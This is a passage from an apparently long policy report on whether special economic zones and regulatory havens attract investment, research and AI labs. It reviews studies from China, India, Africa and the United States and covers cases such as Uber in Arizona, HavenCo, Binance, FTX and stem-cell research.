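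Companies with expensive equipment cared most about political stability. In Malaysia's Kulim zone, where high-tech manufacturers had made large long-term investments, almost 80% of foreign companies mentioned it. Nobody mentioned it in Nigeria's Lekki zone, where investors wanted to sell to Nigerians and tolerated the political instability.

The interviews leave out companies that considered a zone and went elsewhere. The researchers also chose zones that had already attracted a reasonable number of tenants. The share of investment that depended on zone policy could be quite different in a zone that has trouble attracting tenants.

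### Large effects in China

The strongest evidence for zones comes from China, where the government introduced them in waves. *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) compares municipalities that got a zone early with those that got one later. Because both groups eventually got a zone, they should be more alike than municipalities with and without zones.

In her later summary, Wang puts the increase in a municipality's foreign investment per person at 112%. Zones in neighbouring municipalities drew away 33%. A municipality with a zone therefore still gained much more investment than it lost when its neighbours had zones too, which suggests the policy brought in new investment as well as moving it around. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose (2019) cite a smaller increase of 58% from the same research, which would still be large. Wang also found that zones did not crowd out domestic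 investment, and that wages rose faster than the local cost of living.

An early version of Alder, Shao and Zilibotti's study of Chinese cities found that a major zone raised a city's output by 6% to 10%, depending on the type of zone, according to Frick and Rodríguez-Pose. The version published in 2016 put the gain from a national-level zone at about 20%, most of it from investment in buildings and machinery.

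The most detailed evidence is about the zones that China created between 2005 and 2008, which made up 42% of its total. Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, matched records of individual companies to zone boundaries, so they could compare villages inside zones with villages outside. Wang gives the results after two years:

- Villages in zones had 58% more capital than the comparison villages.
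- Output was 49% higher and employment 35% higher.
- The number of companies was 29% higher.
- Wages were 2.9% higher.

New companies accounted for most of the growth, and existing ones changed little. Lu and colleagues estimate a net benefit of $15.62 billion over three years, after costs that were mainly lost corporate tax. Industries that use a lot of machinery gained more than those that use a lot of labour.

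Wang cautions that an entrepreneur who would have started a company in another province may have started it in the zone instead. The records would then show a new company in the zone, but China as a whole would have gained nothing.

These results don't necessarily contradict the global study. The Chinese researchers compared places with zones to similar places without them, while Frick and colleagues examined whether established zones kept growing faster than their countries. A zone can attract a burst of investment and then grow at the national rate.

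### Mixed results in India

India passed a law in 2005 to encourage zones, partly in imitation of China. *Do special economic zones induce developmental spillovers* (Alkon 2018) compared census data from 2001 and 2011 and found that the zones had not improved social and economic conditions nearby. Alkon blames state politicians, who he says used government-owned development corporations to enrich themselves. However, many of the zones were only a few years old in 2011, and broader development may take longer to appear.

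Companies inside the zones did not become more efficient either, on average. In *Place-based policies and firm performance*, Görg and Mulyukova (2024) found no discernible gain in productivity growth after accounting for the kinds of companies that entered. They combined a before-and-after comparison with weights that made companies inside and outside the zones more alike, a method they also describe in the working paper *Place-based policies and agglomeration economies*.

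The average combines different results for private and public zones. According to KCG's *Ownership of Special Economic Zones Matters for their Impact on Firm Productivity* (2025), productivity growth rose in privately run zones and fell in publicly run ones. Directors' pay rose by 10% to 20% in the public zones but did not rise significantly in the private ones. Görg and Mulyukova suspect that political connections and personal gain absorbed some of the benefits.

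India's zones have a better record on jobs. *Place-based policies, structural change and female labor* (Gallé, Overbeck and colleagues, 2024) found that zones increased nearby employment in manufacturing and services while farm work declined, especially among women. The gains appeared around both public and private zones. Hyun and Ravi (2018) found that zones shifted activity from informal businesses to registered ones, which pay taxes and have to follow safety rules. They also saw signs of rising inequality in the short term.

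So the Indian studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a zone can bring factories and jobs to a district without making companies more productive or improving life for most residents. With some qualifications, the studies indicate that zones in India do attract business activity.

### New evidence from Africa

By 2022, 47 African countries had adopted zone policies, and 203 zones were operating. Abagna and colleagues used household surveys from ten countries that together contain more than half of the continent's zones. They compared families living at the same distance from zones that opened at different times. Before the zones opened, nighttime light had followed similar trends across these areas, which makes the comparison more credible.

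Families within 10 kilometres of a zone became richer. Their score on an index of household wealth, which counts things like refrigerators, finished floors and toilets, rose by 0.25 points, roughly what owning a personal computer added to a household's score in Nigeria in 2008. Beyond 10 kilometres there was no significant effect.

People migrated towards the zones, but long-standing residents gained about as much as newcomers. The poor and the better-off both benefited. Women were less likely to work in farming, though no more likely to have a job.

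The study does not measure investment, so we can't tell from it how much of the business in African zones was new to the country. It does show that the zones benefited people nearby, which is evidence against the view that zones outside China achieve nothing.

### Why China may differ

In the early years of China's zones, the law gave foreign companies little protection in most of the country, but a zone gave them property rights along with tax breaks and land. According to Osaka University's *China's special economic zones found to reap billions of dollars* (2020), zones let companies compete on equal terms, with better regulation and infrastructure. Wang thinks this gap in institutions explains much of China's success. A new zone adds much less in a country where companies can already rely on the courts and the power supply.

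She also points out that workers and capital could not move between regions of China as easily as in the United States or Europe, so a zone was less likely to pull them away from other places. In a country where both move freely, she expects zones to shift more activity than they create. Even within China, later zones raised wages less than earlier ones and caused more distortion, probably because companies could choose among many similar sites.

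India also allowed much smaller zones than most countries did, and a single company could have one to itself. Mulyukova suggests that this made political interference and favours more likely than they would be in a large zone with many tenants. A politician can more easily help a friend's business when it is the only one in the zone.

China's huge market may also help explain its zones' success, and it was Moser's main objection to using Shenzhen as a model. *Do Place-Based Policies Work* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2015), an earlier draft of Lu and colleagues' study, found that market potential and transport links were not critical to a zone's success. But it compared Chinese zones with one another, and all of them gave access to the same national market, so the finding doesn't answer Moser's objection.

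The effects of China's zones are also hard to measure. Industrial parks produced about 22% of the country's output and 60% of its exports by 2007, according to World Bank estimates published by the IGC, a research centre on economic growth. When zones are that important, it is hard to find a city they have not affected, so comparisons between cities are less reliable.

### What incentives buy in rich countries

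American states and cities compete for companies with tax breaks and grants. The key measure of whether these incentives work is the "but for" percentage, the share of recipient companies that would have made a different decision without the incentive. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, Bartik (2018) reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive it.

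He thinks many of the studies overestimate the effect, which is one reason to treat 25% as a ceiling. Companies also have reason to exaggerate the effect, since they lose bargaining power if they admit they would have come anyway.

When incentives change only a small percentage of decisions, each project they attract costs the state more, because most of the money goes to companies that would have come anyway. Suppose a state gives 100 projects $10 million each, for a total of $1 billion. If the money changes the decision in 25 cases, the state has paid $40 million for each project it attracted. If it changes only two decisions, the state has paid $500 million for each.

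Nonprofit Quarterly reports that Bartik once estimated state and local incentives at about $50 billion a year, including $47 billion in cash. States collected only $48 billion in corporate income tax at the time. If three-quarters of the cash incentives go to companies that would have made the same decision anyway, about $35 billion a year has no effect on where they invest.

The calculation is slightly more favourable for a tax cut, because a company that would not otherwise have come still pays some tax. Under Argentina's Súper RIGI bill, a data centre with $100 million of taxable profit would cost the government $10 million a year if the company would have come anyway, and bring in $15 million if the tax cut attracted it. The government would break even on corporate tax only if at least 40 of every 100 such projects came because of the cut, which is well above Bartik's range.

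Argentina's incentives might work better than an American state's, though. Few companies would build an enormous data centre in Patagonia without some inducement, just as few would have built a factory in Ethiopia without an industrial park. A ten-point cut in the tax rate may also be worth more than a typical American incentive. But American states share a currency, a legal system and a national market, so a modest payment can decide which one a company chooses. The differences between countries are larger and may outweigh an incentive.

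Governments can attract companies with services as well as cash. At a 2024 forum in Michigan, Bartik argued in *Rethinking Michigan's Economic Development Policies* that services for businesses create jobs at a lower cost than cash incentives. This agrees with the interviews in developing countries, in which zone infrastructure and services ranked ahead of tax relief.

### How little the studies say about lighter rules

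Nearly all this evidence is about factories, taxes and customs. Of the 346 zones in the global study, 241 were for manufacturing, 104 were mixed and only one specialised in services. None of the studies followed companies that trade mainly in software or research. Light measured by satellite would also be a poor gauge of a data centre, which can cost billions of dollars while employing few people and giving off little light.

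Most of the careful comparisons are also between places in the same country. They can show that a Chinese city with a zone did better than one without, but not whether a foreign company chose China over Thailand because of its zones. That choice between countries is the one that matters for an AI haven. The interviews with managers address it directly but rely on what the managers remember about their own motives.

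Hardly anyone has tested whether exemption from substantive rules attracts companies. The closest evidence comes from the global study by Frick and colleagues, which compared zones that exempt employers from national labour regulations with other zones. The exempt zones grew about 15 percentage points less over the five years, but after adjusting for differences between countries and regions, the gap was only half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. The study therefore provides no evidence that the exemption helped, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

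Labour rules are an imperfect stand-in for AI safety rules, because an exemption from labour rules can lower a factory's wage bill every month, while an exemption from testing AI models would save a company money mainly when it releases a new model.

The managers whom Frick and Rodríguez-Pose interviewed did not give weaker safety or environmental rules as a main reason for coming to a zone. Companies that supplied large foreign buyers instead valued zones with good water treatment and waste management, which they needed to meet their customers' environmental standards.

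## Do zones attract research and high-technology firms?

Outside its data centres, a frontier lab resembles a research institute more than a factory, and its specialists mostly want to work near one another. Most research on zones and innovation finds that zones increase patenting, and a large Chinese study finds that they also bring new companies. But the clearest gains came in places that already had some research capacity, and governments usually provided a lot of help.

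### Why research clusters

Technology companies keep opening in Silicon Valley despite very high office rents and salaries, partly because of the labour market. An engineer takes less of a risk by moving to a city with thirty AI employers than to a city with one, because she can leave a bad job without having to move again. Employers there can also fill unusual posts quickly. *Special economic zones and innovation in developing and emerging economies* (Alsharif and Brenner, 2026) cites research showing that companies in clusters invest more in research and take on riskier projects than isolated ones.

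Knowledge also passes more easily between people who meet. Published papers describe experiments that worked but usually leave out the ones that failed. Researchers learn about the failures from colleagues, from friends at other companies, and by changing jobs.

Specialised suppliers and investors gather where they have enough customers. A large cluster can support patent lawyers, chip designers and venture capitalists who would struggle to make a living in a smaller place.

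These advantages make it hard for companies to leave an existing cluster. They also make a new cluster hard to start, because the first company to arrive in an empty zone gets none of them.

### Patents in 28 pairs of cities

Most research on zones and innovation covers a single country, usually China. Alsharif and Brenner compared 28 pairs of cities across developing and emerging economies. Both cities in a pair were in the same country, but only one had a special economic zone. They looked for cities of similar size and economic background, and considered whether each had a university, a port and an airport. They counted patents from 1980 to 2021 in the European Patent Office's worldwide database.

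Patenting followed similar trends in cities with and without zones before the zones opened, then increased more in the cities with zones. The effect was clear in high-tech industries and weak in low-tech ones. Patents increased significantly in electrical engineering and chemistry, but not in mechanical engineering.

Alsharif and Brenner conclude that zones rarely attracted foreign research, which matters for AI havens. A patent names both an inventor and an applicant, usually the company that owns it. If a foreign company opens a laboratory in a zone but files its patents from headquarters, the zone gains inventors but no applicants. The number of patents rose at least as much when the researchers counted applicants as when they counted inventors. The gains came from companies based in the city, which had either moved there or become more innovative, but the researchers couldn't determine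 which.

The researchers left out countries with little or no patenting, so their result applies only where some research capacity exists. They note that some of the excluded countries have several zones and still produce almost no patents. The sample is also small, and they judged each city's starting economy partly from historical accounts.

Frick and colleagues found slower growth in high-tech zones, but they measured growth by how bright the zones were at night. Their finding doesn't contradict this result, because a city can gain patents without its zone getting brighter.

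### China's high-technology zones

China's national high-tech zones are the largest experiment of this kind. They resemble the science parks that universities and governments have built elsewhere. The first opened in 1988 in Zhongguancun, Beijing's university district, and there were 146 by the end of 2016. Companies in them can get lower income tax, cheaper land and quick registration. To qualify, a company must spend at least 3% of its revenue on research and development, and at least 30% of its employees must have higher education.

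In *Do Place-Based Policies Promote Local Innovation and Entrepreneurship?*, Tian and Xu (2022) studied 473 Chinese cities from 1985 to 2014. They compared changes in cities where a zone opened with changes in cities that had no zone at the time. In a second test, they matched 105 zone cities with 105 similar cities and compared the four years before each zone opened with the four years after.

| Outcome | Estimated increase, all cities | Extra per city per year, matched cities |
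|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | 36.9% | 12.8 |
| Patents granted | 50.3% | 5.1 |
| Citations of those patents (adjusted) | 17.5% | 0.5 |
| New companies | 12.9% | 837 |

The matched figures for patents are modest for a whole city. But most of these zones opened by the early 1990s, when Chinese companies filed few patents, so a small number of additional patents could be a large percentage increase. The increase in new companies is more impressive.

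The selection problem is serious because local governments may have put zones in their most promising cities to win national approval. Tian and Xu therefore repeated the analysis using only zones the central government had created itself, partly to help poorer regions catch up, and found similar results. They also reran the analysis as if every zone had opened three years earlier and found no effect, as one would expect if the zones were the cause.

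Tian and Xu then looked for the reasons. After a zone opened, companies in the city paid lower taxes, paid less for land, had lower administrative costs, and received more early-stage venture capital. The city also had more college students but no more school pupils, which suggests that it was gaining talent and not just people. Together, these changes account for 53% to 82% of the effect, depending on the calculation.

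Lighter administration here means fewer officials and faster approvals. High-tech zones had about a tenth to an eighth as many administrative staff as other districts. The study is therefore good evidence in favor of quick paperwork, but it did not test whether companies came to escape safety rules.

Cities close to a new zone gained more patents and companies than distant ones, so the zones don't seem to have prospered by taking research from their neighbours. Xu, Li and Meng (2025), in *Special economic zones and inter-prefecture collaborative innovation*, also found that newer Chinese zones increased joint patent applications with other areas by 25% to 28%. The government had told these zones to specialise in industries that suited their region.

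Location still mattered a great deal. *Spatial Misallocation* examines China's closure of many development zones at once in 2004. Companies that lost their zone became 6.5% less productive on average. The loss was 9.62% within 500 kilometres of the country's three major seaports, with no significant effect farther away. These results measure productivity rather than research, but they suggest that the same policies can be valuable in one place and nearly worthless in another.

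### How far patent counts can be trusted

Researchers like patents as a measure of invention because they come with dates and addresses and follow similar rules in most countries. But many zones reward companies for filing patents and help them with the legal work, so a zone can raise its patent count without producing more inventions. Low-value patents are common in China, and *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* is largely about them.

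Tian and Xu reduced this problem by counting only invention patents, which Chinese examiners check more strictly than other types. They also counted citations, a rough measure of a patent's influence. Citations increased by a smaller percentage than patents granted, so the extra patents may have been less influential on average. Their count of new companies avoids the problem but includes every registered business, from software companies to restaurants.

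Patents are an even poorer measure of frontier AI. Labs publish some of their methods and keep others secret, and a lab could train the world's best model without patenting anything. A city could also double its AI patents without hosting any company able to train such a model. The patent studies are useful evidence that zones can increase ordinary commercial research, but much weaker evidence on whether a zone could attract a frontier lab.

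### China's AI pilot zones

China provides the closest thing to a direct test of AI zones. It has created them under two programmes with similar names. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the first "innovation and development" pilot zone, in Beijing, in February 2019. It had approved 11 by March 2020 and planned about 20 by 2023. A separate programme of "innovation and application" zones also began in 2019, starting with Shanghai.

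For its AI pilot zones, the Chinese government chose places that were already strong in AI. Under the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), an applicant needed universities with AI institutes, strong research teams and, in principle, an existing high-tech or innovation zone. Its core AI industry had to be worth more than 5 billion yuan, about $700 million. *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the aim as expanding AI where it had "already taken firm root". Even Deqing, the only county among the first 11 zones, is close to Hangzhou, a major technology centre.

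Han, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance*, studied the application zones using data on 283 cities from 2012 to 2023. Only nine of the cities count as having a zone, including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The researchers measured innovation with a standardised index based on the value of each city's patents. They estimated that a zone raised the index by 2.19 units, which would be an enormous effect, since one unit should be a standard deviation, a common measure of how much cities differ. Another method, better suited to zones that open in different years, gave 0.75, about a third as much.

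Even the lower figure may be too high, because the nine cities were much bigger than most of the others. Suppose a large city scores 1,000 on an innovation index and a small one scores 10. If both scores rise by 15%, the large city gains 150 points and the small one gains 1.5. Comparing points would make a zone in the large city look very successful, although both scores rose at the same rate.

The yearly figures give some reason to suspect this. In eight of the nine cities, the index grew more slowly in 2023 than in any other year since 2013. Han and colleagues think the pandemic probably caused the slowdown. They also found no significant difference in trends before the zones opened, which counts against the suspicion, but nine cities is a very small sample for such a test.

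Research on the science ministry's zones has similar limits. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* reports that companies affected by the policy applied for more green patents, but this doesn't show that AI researchers moved to the zones.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI developers, started in Hangzhou and Beijing in 2023, when both cities had pilot zones. The zones may have helped, but both cities had leading universities and large technology companies long before the zones began in 2019. No study has tested whether an AI zone can create a research cluster in a place that lacks one, and the ministry's entry conditions largely ruled out such places.

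### What a new zone can create, and how long it takes

A government can provide money and buildings fairly quickly, and suppliers can follow once they have customers. China has provided money and buildings on a scale that few countries could match. According to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, the country's government venture funds invested $912 billion in a decade, with about 23% of that, or $210 billion, going to AI-related companies.

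A shared labour market takes longer to develop. A zone can recruit some experts from abroad, but it needs several good employers before a specialist can change jobs without leaving the zone. The informal exchange of knowledge probably comes last, because it depends on many people having worked at more than one local company.

In the cross-country study, the increase in patents became clear only after about five to ten years. Tian and Xu found a difference in China within four years, perhaps partly because local governments already ran many of the zones before they gained national status.

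Two famous science parks, both of which had researchers nearby from the start, also took time to develop. Research Triangle Park in North Carolina opened in 1959 near three universities but had few tenants until IBM decided to come in 1965. Taiwan opened the Hsinchu Science Park in 1980, next to two universities and a state research institute. TSMC, now the world's leading maker of advanced chips, grew out of that institute only in 1987.

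Five to ten years is a long time in AI, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022. A zone that starts from nothing today might have a working cluster in the 2030s, when the industry could look very different.

A frontier lab might avoid the wait by bringing its own cluster. It employs enough specialists to exchange ideas internally, and it is rich enough to attract suppliers. Studies of ordinary companies can't rule this out. But the zone would then depend on one employer, and researchers who wanted to leave the lab would have to leave the zone too.

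### Support under an active state

China's AI zones gave cities some freedom to try out policies on data, intellectual property, security and taxes. But the science ministry reviewed each city's plan before approving a zone, required a report every year, and wanted to copy successful policies across the country. China also introduced national rules for public generative AI services in 2023, which apply in the pilot cities too. The studies therefore compare cities that had extra support with cities that did not, and provide little evidence about what would happen if a government removed oversight.

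Han and colleagues report that the benefits of the AI zones were smaller where government intervened more. However, they measured intervention by government spending as a share of the local economy. A city can have a large budget and light rules, so the finding doesn't show that less regulation would increase the benefits.

High-tech companies may even come to zones for stronger legal protection. Alsharif and Brenner suggest that better courts, more reliable contracts and stronger intellectual property rights help explain why zones increased high-tech patenting. A company that spends years on an invention needs to know that competitors can't copy it. A promise not to regulate AI doesn't by itself provide that protection.

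## Do companies move to escape regulation?

Regulatory flight occurs when a company moves itself or its activity to another jurisdiction because of regulation. Few zones have lifted substantive rules, so zones as a whole provide little evidence about it. But factories, banks and technology companies have all faced strict rules in one place and lax ones in another, and some of them moved. They usually moved only one part of the business, and several of the best-known moves ended badly.

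### Polluting factories

When a country tightens its environmental rules, some dirty production may shift to places with laxer ones. Economists call this the pollution haven effect. Chiappini and Gerard (2025) recall in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments* that early research found so little sign of it that some called it a "popular myth".

One likely reason is that most companies spend too little on pollution controls to justify abandoning a factory to avoid them. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) reports that the average American industry spent 1.22% of its value added (revenue minus bought-in materials) on operating pollution controls between 1977 and 1986. The share ranged from 0.025% for magazine publishers to 11.8% for producers of metals such as copper and aluminium.

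Still, a small cost should have a small effect, and Levinson and Taylor blame faulty comparisons for the failure to find one. Most early studies compared different industries at one point in time. Such a comparison shows that the United States imported more from Mexico in industries where pollution control was cheap, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were moving to escape regulation. But Mexico's cheap labour probably gave it an advantage in labour-intensive industries, which happen to be fairly clean, and this hid any effect of the rules.

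Relocation can also distort measures of how heavily an industry is regulated. Suppose half of an industry is dirty and spends 10% of value added on pollution control, while the other half is clean and spends 2%. The average is 6%. If the dirty half moves abroad, the average falls to 2%, and the industry that lost the most to regulation looks lightly regulated.

Levinson and Taylor therefore followed 130 industries over time and compared each with its own past. Where the cost of pollution control rose most, net imports (imports minus exports) from both Mexico and Canada also rose most. Their main estimates, in 1982 dollars, are:

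| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Average industry: extra net imports due to pollution control costs | $14 million | $79 million |
| As a share of the growth in trade | 9% | 13% |
| The 20 industries whose costs rose most: extra net imports | $82 million | $453 million |
| As a share of the growth in trade | 57% | 76% |

The figures for the hardest-hit industries are rough because they apply a relationship estimated for all industries to the most extreme ones. The method also assumes that the location of an industry's plants within the United States affected its foreign trade only through regulation, and that assumption failed a standard test. A simpler method that doesn't rely on this assumption gives effects about half to two-thirds as large. Both methods indicate that some production shifted abroad, but neither shows whether American companies moved there or lost sales to foreign rivals.

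Whether companies move depends on how easily they can relocate as well as how much regulation costs them. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2003) found that the industries with the highest pollution control costs were also the hardest to move. Averages across industries therefore hide the effect of regulation, since the companies with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Among polluting industries that could move easily, the paper found a significant effect on imports.

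Companies also respond to regulation more by opening fewer new plants than by closing existing ones. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, a review of the research, cites a study of American counties that failed the federal standard for ozone, a component of smog. Companies in ozone-producing industries opened 26% to 45% fewer new plants there, while existing plants survived longer than elsewhere. The review also reports that paper companies with poor compliance records were the most likely to avoid states with strict rules. A haven may therefore attract more than its share of companies that struggle to comply.

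Research on foreign investment is less settled. *A meta-analysis of FDI and environmental regulations* (Rezza, 2015) attributes the conflicting results to differences in data and models. Chiappini and Gerard recently compared 111 countries from 2001 to 2018 and found that those with weaker rules received more foreign investment. Investors responded more to formal commitments than to how well countries enforced them. However, the study measures formal commitments by counting climate laws and environmental treaties, which only roughly reflect what a particular factory has to do.

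### Banks

A bank can move money abroad far more easily than a manufacturer can move a smelter. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found that bank money tended to flow from strict countries to lenient ones. The study tracked the foreign loans and investments of banks from 26 mostly rich countries between 1996 and 2007. It used surveys of regulators to score how strictly each country limited banks' activities, how much capital banks had to hold, what they had to disclose and how powerful their supervisors were.

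Other things being equal, foreign claims grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster on the country that restricted banks' activities least than on the one that restricted them most. This difference is sizeable, since foreign claims on the average country grew by about 2.9% a year.

The banks kept their headquarters where they were and expanded through foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary is a separate company that follows the host country's rules, whereas loans made directly from headquarters often remain subject to the rules at home. Houston and colleagues sorted 301 large banks into four groups by size and profit. In three of the groups, banks from strictly regulated countries had more foreign subsidiaries than banks from lightly regulated ones. The exception was the smaller, less profitable banks, which perhaps could not afford to expand abroad. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border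 Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) found a similar pattern in 916 cross-border takeovers, where the buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than the banks they bought.

But light rules attracted much less money to countries where lenders and owners had weak legal protection. In one set of estimates, growth in foreign claims was 6 points higher where creditors' rights were one standard deviation stronger, but only 2.6 points higher under the lightest restrictions on banks' activities than under the heaviest. Countries whose bank supervisors were independent of the government also received less foreign money, so the ideal destination had courts that enforced debts and light supervision of banks.

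Governments may also have changed their rules in response to the flow of money. The researchers tried to rule this out by predicting each country's rules from features such as its latitude and how long it had been independent. Those features could affect banking in other ways, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Tax havens

Tax havens show what companies look for in a haven, although taxes are not safety rules. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) compared about 40 havens with the rest of the world. The havens were mostly small and rich, as was already known. They were also unusually well governed, on an index that covers corruption, the rule of law, political stability, government effectiveness and democratic accountability. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the chance of being a tax haven rises from 26% with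 governance like Brazil's to 61% with governance like Portugal's.

The likely explanation is credibility. A company that invests because taxes are low needs to believe they will stay low and that the government will not seize its property. A badly governed country can announce the same tax rate, but investors have less reason to trust it. This would explain why only 31 of 75 small countries and territories are havens, although economic theory suggests nearly all of them would gain from becoming one (Dharmapala 2023, *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens*).

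American companies' investments fit this explanation. In the better-governed half of 55 countries, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6% more American investment. In the other half, lower taxes had no detectable link with investment.

Good government might also be a result of being a haven, since havens grow rich and can afford competent officials. Dharmapala and Hines found that places with efficient bureaucracies in the early 1980s were more likely to be havens in 2004, but most of those havens already had that status by the early 1980s. Nobody has good enough data on earlier decades to settle the question.

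By contrast, Chiappini and Gerard found that weak environmental rules attracted more investment in emerging economies and in more corrupt countries. Perhaps a manufacturer that goes abroad for cheap labour already expects corruption, while a company that books its profits in a tax haven has little reason to be there except the law. On this evidence, reliable institutions matter most to companies that move mainly for the law.

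New havens may also appear when demand for them rises. Dharmapala describes research by Laffitte, who found that 48 jurisdictions made 148 legal reforms associated with tax havens during the twentieth century. Such reforms became more likely after other countries in the region raised taxes.

### Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona

The most direct case of a technology company leaving over a safety rule began in December 2016, when Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco. California required a $150 permit, and permit holders had to report crashes and each time a human driver took over. Uber argued that its cars didn't need a permit because an employee sat behind the wheel. Twenty other companies had already obtained one. After a week, the state cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and Uber trucked the cars to Arizona.

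Arizona required no special permit and no such reports. Its governor, Doug Ducey, had invited companies to test there and publicly mocked California's bureaucracy. Uber moved its cars within days and hired test drivers locally, but kept its headquarters in San Francisco and the centre of its self-driving research in Pittsburgh. It obtained California's permit in March 2017, less than three months after leaving.

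On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The employee behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests eight days later. In May, Uber closed its Arizona operation and dismissed about 300 workers, and in 2020 it sold its self-driving division.

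The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents in the United States, named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight. California's rules might not have prevented the death, because California did not check how well companies supervised their test drivers. But the reports it required would have given outsiders some information about how often Uber's drivers had to intervene.

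Much of the industry stayed in Arizona. Waymo, Google's sister company, kept testing around Phoenix and opened a paid taxi service there in December 2018. It also held a permit in California, where it later ran one of its largest services. Waymo evidently valued Arizona's roads and weather as well as its light rules, and could accept stricter rules where it wanted the customers.

### HavenCo on Sealand

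HavenCo tried to offer an escape from almost all law. In 2000 a group of internet entrepreneurs, including Ryan Lackey and Sean Hastings, began renting out servers on Sealand, a disused wartime fort about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former army major, had occupied the fort in the 1960s and declared it an independent country. No state recognised it, and Britain extended its territorial waters to include it in 1987. HavenCo promised to protect customers' data from governments and lawsuits. It banned only a few uses, including child pornography, spam and hacking.

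In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), law professor James Grimmelmann recounts the history of HavenCo, a company that hosted data on a sea fort off the English coast. It attracted about a dozen customers, most of them online casinos. Customers could put their data on the fort, but they, their staff and their bank accounts stayed on land, so a court that could not seize a server could still fine or jail its owner. For most businesses, an ordinary data centre in a country with suitable laws was cheaper and more reliable.

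HavenCo also depended on two governments it could not control, Britain's and Sealand's. Its internet connection ran through Britain, which could have cut it off. Its premises belonged to the Bates family, who were also Sealand's government, so HavenCo had no independent court to appeal to. The family did not want to provoke Britain, and fell out with Lackey partly over which customers to accept. He left in 2002, and the family took over the business. The service shut down in 2008.

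Grimmelmann mainly argues that a business trying to escape the law still needs law to protect it from its landlord and its partners. HavenCo is an extreme case, since Sealand had neither recognition nor working courts. A recognized country with working courts would have given HavenCo that protection, but it would not have let the business escape the law, because customers would still have been within reach of the law at home.

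### Cryptocurrency exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges, where people trade digital currencies such as Bitcoin, have moved more often than almost any other business. Binance, which became the largest, started in China in 2017 and moved to Japan when China ordered exchanges to close that September. After Japan's regulator issued it a warning in March 2018, Binance announced a move to Malta, which was writing lenient rules to attract the industry. In 2020, Malta's regulator said it had never authorised Binance, which by then claimed to have no headquarters.

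Binance could move its staff and registration within months because its product was software, but many of its customers lived in the United States, and American law on money laundering and sanctions applied to anyone who served them. In 2023 the company pleaded guilty to breaking those laws, agreed to pay $4.3 billion and left the American market. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. In December 2025, after years of avoiding regulators, Binance obtained full licences from Abu Dhabi's financial free zone.

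FTX, a rival exchange, moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, shortly after the Bahamas passed a law to license such companies. It collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Bahamian police arrested its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and the Bahamas extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their money by February 2023, because Japan's strict rules, which had made it unattractive to some exchanges, required the subsidiary to hold customers' assets separately. Most other customers waited until 2025 or longer.

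Bitcoin mining is a better guide to how quickly computing equipment can move. Miners run warehouses of specialised computers that process transactions in return for new coins. China banned mining in the spring of 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44% in May to zero in July, though some mining continued there secretly. By August the United States had 35% and Kazakhstan 18%. Kazakhstan had cheap electricity but soon ran short, and it cut off many of the newcomers the following winter. Mining is unusually easy to move because the machines need little besides power and a modest internet connection. A ban also leaves their owners little choice.

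### Stem-cell research after 2001

Scientists faced a different kind of restriction in August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. The policy did not ban any research, and scientists could still create new lines with private money.

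Furman, Murray and Stern measured the effects in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) by counting later papers that cited the field's founding discoveries. They compared American output with that of other countries and with output in a similar new field of biology that the policy did not affect. American research on these stem cells fell 35% to 40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered. Scientists at elite American universities and Americans who worked with partners abroad led the recovery.

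A few scientists did leave. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell researcher in San Francisco, moved to the University of Cambridge in 2001, shortly before Bush's announcement, because he doubted that his work would receive public support at home. Most stayed and found other money. Harvard researchers created new cell lines with private funds, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research. President Obama lifted the federal limits in 2009.

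The scientists who went to Britain were still regulated, since a British regulator had to license every project that used human embryos. Britain attracted them because the research was legal, publicly funded and unlikely to lose support suddenly. They were looking for stable support, so their move is weak evidence that scientists would relocate to avoid safety rules.

### When companies leave

These cases are not a random sample, because people are more likely to remember the companies that left and ended in disaster than the twenty that paid $150 for a permit. The large studies avoid this problem but contain less evidence about technology. Together, the cases and studies suggest four conditions that make companies likely to leave.

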